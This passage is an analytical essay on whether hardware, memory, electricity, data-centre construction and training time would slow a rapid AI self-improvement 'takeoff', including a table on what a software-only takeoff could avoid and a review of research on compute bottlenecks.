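In 2026, AI companies complained about shortages of chips, memory and electricity, not about the ultimate physical limits. They were spending heavily to get more of all three. Tom's Hardware reported that year that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, though not all of it was for AI. If the total kept growing at that rate, it would exceed the world's current annual output in about nine years, so money will constrain growth well before Landauer's limit does.

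Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it sells a few dozen of them a year. TSMC of Taiwan uses them to make most leading AI chips. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024.

AI chips need fast memory beside them to hold the model, and three companies make nearly all of this memory. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026.

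*Electricity.* In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. A thousand data centres of that size would use more than a quarter of the world's electricity. Getting a connection matters more than the price of power. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an H100 chip at $30,000 and the price of its electricity over five years at about $3,000, but new power plants and grid connections often take years.

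In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 chips in an empty factory in Memphis in 122 days, a speed that astonished the industry. That is about 29 times as long as Vinge's 100 hours, and it doesn't include the time needed to make the chips.

These constraints make a takeoff in hours practically impossible if it needs much new hardware. They don't rule out a takeoff over several years, because companies could build a great deal in that time. They also support Bradbury's general point better than his own examples did, because the delays come from ordinary factories and power lines on Earth.

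### What a software-only takeoff could avoid

An AI might improve only its software and run on chips that people had already installed. It would then escape some of these delays and not others:

| Constraint | How long people need to add more | Could better software avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | three to four years | Yes |
| Data centres | about four months at the very fastest | Yes |
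| Power plants and grid connections | often several years | Yes |
| Memory | until new chips arrive | Partly, if models become smaller |
| Computing power for experiments | until new chips arrive | Disputed |
| Training runs | about three months for a large model | Only if the AI can improve without a long run |

Most of the disagreement is about experiments. A cleverer researcher can choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of a team that can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of full size, and so can run a thousand times as many. But they point out that a fixed advantage like this gives only a one-time boost. If each generation of models needs larger experiments, computing power will run short again.

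Whitfill and Wu's data are too limited to establish how far labour can replace computing power. Their two conflicting estimates both come from the same 27 yearly observations. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because they had that ratio for only one company in one year.

Later theoretical work hasn't settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers, but explicitly leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the feedback loops in AI development aren't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration on their own, though they seem to be getting stronger.

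Training time may be the hardest of these limits to overcome in a takeoff that lasts hours. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Changing the model usually means training it, and a three-month training run is about 22 times as long as Vinge's 100-hour takeoff. To fit many rounds of improvement into 100 hours, an AI would have to find large gains that need only minutes or hours of training on the computers it already has.
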